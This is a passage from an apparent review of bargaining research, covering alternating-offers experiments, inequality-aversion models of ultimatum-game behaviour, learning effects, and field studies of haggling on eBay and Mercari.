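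People also accept extreme splits in some two-person games. *Gaming with Fairness*, Zwick and Mak's review of alternating-offers experiments, reports that the result depends on how delay costs the players money. When Eythan Weg, Amnon Rapoport and Dan Felsenthal used discount factors of 0.9 and 0.5, the opener should in theory have got 91 per cent if more patient than the other player and 18 per cent if less patient. On average, the final offers gave the more patient openers less than the less patient ones, as if the players were trying to equalise the money each took home after discounting.

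The same team replaced discounting with a fixed cost per round. Players bargained over 30 shekels, and each round cost one player 0.1 shekels and the other 2.5. In theory, the low-cost player should get nearly everything, and with experience the low-cost players mostly did.

Zwick and Mak suggest that people insist on fairness less when it costs them more, and some arithmetic supports this. At the predicted 91:9 split, a round of delay with discounting costs the weak player 4.5 points out of 100 and the strong player 9.1, so a refusal hurts the strong player more. With fixed costs, a refusal costs the weak player 8.3 points and the strong player only 0.3.

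A further experiment by Weg and Rami Zwick fits this account. Pairs divided $20, and each round cost one player $2.00 and the other $0.10. In half the games either player could quit, which left both with no share of the money and the costs they had run up. A player who quits gives up only what he could still have got, and he destroys the other side's gain. In theory the option changes nothing, because quitting isn't credible. When the low-cost player opened and nobody could quit, 59 per cent of experienced pairs reached agreements that gave that player at least 80 per cent of the money. None did when quitting was possible. Players with high costs quit in only 4 of 108 games, so the possibility of quitting was enough to change the agreements.

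An experiment with private values also supports the theory. *Discounting in finite time bargaining experiments* reports that Jack Fanning and Andrew Kloosterman found strong support for the Coase conjecture in a laboratory game without a deadline.

### Dislike of unequal shares

Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt proposed the best-known explanation in 1999. People care about their own money but also dislike having less than others, and to a lesser degree dislike having more. If a player gets x and the other gets y, the player's utility is

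x − α × (y − x) when the other gets more, and x − β × (x − y) when the other gets less,

where β is no larger than α and lies between 0 and 1.

With a surplus of 1, a responder who receives an offer s below one half gets s − α(1 − 2s) by accepting and 0 by refusing. The lowest acceptable share is therefore

s = α/(1 + 2α).

The smallest share a responder will accept depends on α, the strength of her dislike of getting less than the proposer. It is 0 for a purely selfish responder, 25 per cent for α = 0.5, 33 per cent for α = 1 and 44 per cent for α = 4. However high α is, she never refuses half. A proposer offers more than is needed for acceptance only if β, the strength of his dislike of getting more than the responder, is above one half, because each unit he gives up costs him 1 and narrows the gap by 2. A proposer with a lower β tries to offer exactly the responder's minimum. If he doesn't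 know it, he is like a seller who names one price without knowing the buyer's value, and some offers are refused.

The formula also accounts for counteroffers that would give the responder less than the offer he refused. Suppose a responder refuses 30 out of 100 and then proposes an equal split of the remaining 50. He prefers 25 each to the 70:30 split if 30 − 40α is less than 25, which is true for any α above 1/8.

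The formula can also explain why the same people bid away the whole surplus when they compete as proposers. With more than two players, it averages the comparisons over all the others. Suppose nine proposers face one responder and the best offer so far is 80. A proposer who loses gets nothing, and trails the responder by 80 and the winner by 20. If he offers 81, he gets 19 and trails only the responder, by 62, so outbidding raises his utility for any α and any β below 1. Disliking inequality gives him no reason to hold back, because no single proposer can prevent it.

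Fear of refusal explains much of proposers' generosity. In the dictator game, where the responder must accept any offer, the most common offer is zero when real money is at stake, although some people still give half. In Bolton and Zwick's impunity game, the responder can refuse his own share but cannot affect the proposer's. In the last five rounds, every proposer made the selfish offer.

### Where the formula falls short

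Fehr and Schmidt's formula depends only on the final payoffs, but some behaviour seems to depend on how the players reached them. Falk describes a "best-shot" game in which two people in turn pay for units of a public good, and both benefit from the larger contribution. If the first pays for nothing, the second does best by paying for four units, which leaves the first with $3.70 and the second with $0.42. People learned to play this way even when they knew each other's payoffs. But by the formula, anyone with an α above 0.22, who would refuse 15 per cent in an ultimatum game as most responders do, would rather contribute nothing and leave both with zero. Falk's explanation is that people judge intentions as well as amounts. The second player may not see the first player's choice as the insult that a low offer is.

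The repeated offers that Gneezy and colleagues studied raise a similar doubt. When a responder turned down 13 tokens out of 25, the proposer ended the game in 25 of 128 cases. If an offer of 14 was sure to be accepted next, ending the game meant giving up 11 tokens to avoid being 3 behind. The formula explains this only with an α of about 3.7, and someone with that α would refuse anything below 44 per cent in an ultimatum game. It seems more likely that these proposers thought their offer was fair and resented the refusal. Each token was worth five cents, so they also lost little money by ending the game.

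Responders may instead refuse to teach proposers to offer more. Abbink, Sadrieh and Zamir (1999) tested this by not telling proposers how responders had reacted to unequal offers. Responders still refused often, but less often than when proposers were told. So both motives matter, and teaching can't explain the refusals that remained.

### Looking ahead and learning

People can dislike unequal shares while fully understanding the game, but some evidence shows that they also don't reason backwards from the last round. Eric Johnson and colleagues (2002) hid the size of the surplus in each round behind boxes on a screen, which opened when a player moved the mouse over them. Güth and Kocher report that participants made opening offers without having looked up the later amounts, which are needed to work out the theoretical split.

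Berninghaus, Güth and Schosser (2012) also tracked what people looked up, in a game where chance decided whether another round would follow. Participants who started with the shortest games did reason backwards at first, which suggests that people can do it when the problem is small enough.

Short-sightedness explains why the players who made the first offers in Neelin's experiment paid attention only to the second round. It can't explain refusals in the ultimatum game, where the responder has nothing to look ahead to. Refusals must have another cause, and because both causes can affect behavior in an experiment with several rounds, tests of the theory of alternating offers are harder to interpret than tests of the ultimatum game.

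If inexperience were the main problem, practice should bring people closer to the theory, but the evidence is mixed. In Zwick and Mak's account, Binmore and his co-authors argue that people arrive with rules of thumb, such as equal division, and replace them when those rules stop working. In a later experiment, participants first played against robots that steered them towards one of several outcomes. When they then played each other, they started from that outcome and drifted to an exact Nash equilibrium. *An Experimental Test of Rubinstein's Bargaining Model* likewise finds that short-sighted adjustment from one game to the next predicts the direction in which opening proposals change. Its model fits their size only after adding a bias towards refusing unequal offers.

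By contrast, players in Anderhub and colleagues' experiment hardly changed their splits over 48 games, and those in Güth and Tietz's moved away from the theoretical prediction. One reason may be that the two sides learn at different speeds. When a responder refuses 20 out of 100, the responder loses 20 and the proposer loses 80. Proposers therefore have a stronger reason to raise their offers than responders have to stop refusing, so offers can settle near half before responders learn to accept less.

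What people learn also depends on whom they meet. Eyal Winter and Zamir mixed computer programs into groups playing the ultimatum game without telling the participants. In a group of 20 people without programs, offers in the last ten rounds averaged 42 out of 100. In another group of 20, they gradually added programs that offered and accepted between 13 and 16. Offers there fell to 29, and the most common one was 20. When the programs insisted on nearly half, offers rose to 49. The norm of equal division looks much less fixed here than in the experiments without programs, though shifting it took tens of rounds and a population of unusually tolerant responders.

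### Selling money on eBay

Outside the laboratory, researchers can usually see the price but not what the object is worth to the buyer or the seller, so they can't tell how the two divided the surplus. Gizatulina and Gorelkina (2016), in *Selling money on eBay*, avoided part of this problem by selling Amazon gift cards, which have an obvious value. They listed cards worth 5 to 500 euros on eBay's German site, in a format that lets buyers propose a price. The buyers did not know they were in an experiment.

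The 221 listings attracted 358 offers, which averaged 73 per cent of the card's value. The percentage did not depend on the value of the card. Offers also did not vary with the number of earlier offers, which buyers could see on the page.

The 73 per cent is not the seller's share of the surplus. A buyer who offers 80 for a card worth 100 may believe that somebody else will offer 60, and so be giving the seller half of the remaining 40. Or he may expect a rival offer of just under 80 and be giving away nothing. Gizatulina and Gorelkina write each offer as

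b = c + s(1 − c),

where c is what the buyer thinks the seller could get elsewhere and s is the share of the surplus that he offers. They then look for distributions of c and s that together reproduce the observed offers. By their estimate, buyers offered sellers 29 per cent of the surplus on average. Nearly half offered between 40 and 50 per cent, and more than a quarter offered no more than 10. In the published version, Gizatulina and Gorelkina (2021), in *Selling "Money" on eBay*, the average is one quarter.

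These figures resemble laboratory results, but they depend on the method. No single offer reveals both c and s, and the calculation assumes that the two are independent and that nobody offers more than half. As the 2016 paper points out in a footnote, the data would fit equally well if all buyers were selfish and differed only in their guesses about the competition. It dismisses that solution as meaningless and looks for smooth distributions instead. I find the estimate plausible, but the offers don't rule out selfish buyers. The researchers also let every offer expire, so the experiment doesn't show which offers real sellers would have refused.

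### Haggling in large datasets

*Discounting in finite time bargaining experiments* summarises two studies that use very large numbers of recorded offers and counteroffers. Matthew Backus and colleagues (2020) studied millions of exchanges from an online marketplace. Much of the behaviour fits a model in which the two sides don't know each other's values, but the bargainers also responded to concessions with concessions and tended to propose a price halfway between the last two offers. Daniel Keniston and colleagues (2021) found the same habit of splitting the difference in data from a range of real settings.

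In Rubinstein's model, the opening offer is accepted, so it sets the final price. If people instead split the difference, a seller who asks for 100 and is offered 40 settles at 70, and one who asks for 120 and is offered 40 settles at 80. The rule treats both sides equally at each step, but an extreme opening still gets a better price unless it drives the other side away. The equal splits found in experiments divide a surplus whose size both players know. People can split the difference between two offers without knowing the size of the surplus, which may be why the practice is so common in real bargaining, but the two sides don't necessarily gain equally from it.

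### Offers that bind the buyer

Models of alternating offers assume that the two sides trade once an offer is accepted. In *Buyer Commitment in Bilateral Bargaining*, Kuno (2026) studies 12,451 listings of one iPhone model in 2020 and 2021 on Mercari, a Japanese marketplace for second-hand goods. Buyers haggled in the public comments under a listing. A seller who agreed to a discount lowered the posted price, but the buyer was not obliged to pay it, and someone else could buy the phone first. In 37 per cent of cases, the buyer whose offer the seller had accepted did not complete the purchase.

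About 41 per cent of offers came with a promise of immediate payment. At the same discount, sellers were 27 percentage points more likely to accept these offers. Without the promise, a buyer would have had to ask for a discount about 20 points smaller to raise the chance of acceptance as much. Buyers who made the promise were also 9 points less likely to back out. However, buyers chose whether to promise, so part of the difference may reflect the kind of buyer who makes promises.

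Kuno then estimated a model of bargaining and search, and simulated a rule that would make every accepted offer binding. Sellers would gain 267 yen each on average, buyers would lose 195, and the platform would gain 28 yen per listing. Sellers would no longer lose time to buyers who disappear, so they would raise their list prices by about 281 yen, and buyers would make fewer counteroffers. The total net gain would be 138 yen per listing, about 1 per cent of the average list price.

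Kuno's simulation assumes that buyers and sellers know each other's valuations, which fits poorly with haggling between strangers. The estimates of what buyers would pay are also imprecise, with a lower-quartile value of minus 25,000 yen for a phone. The direction of the effects seems more reliable than their size. A buyer gets a better price if they can promise to pay and other buyers can't. The simulation suggests that when the platform requires everyone to make this promise, most of the benefit goes to the sellers.
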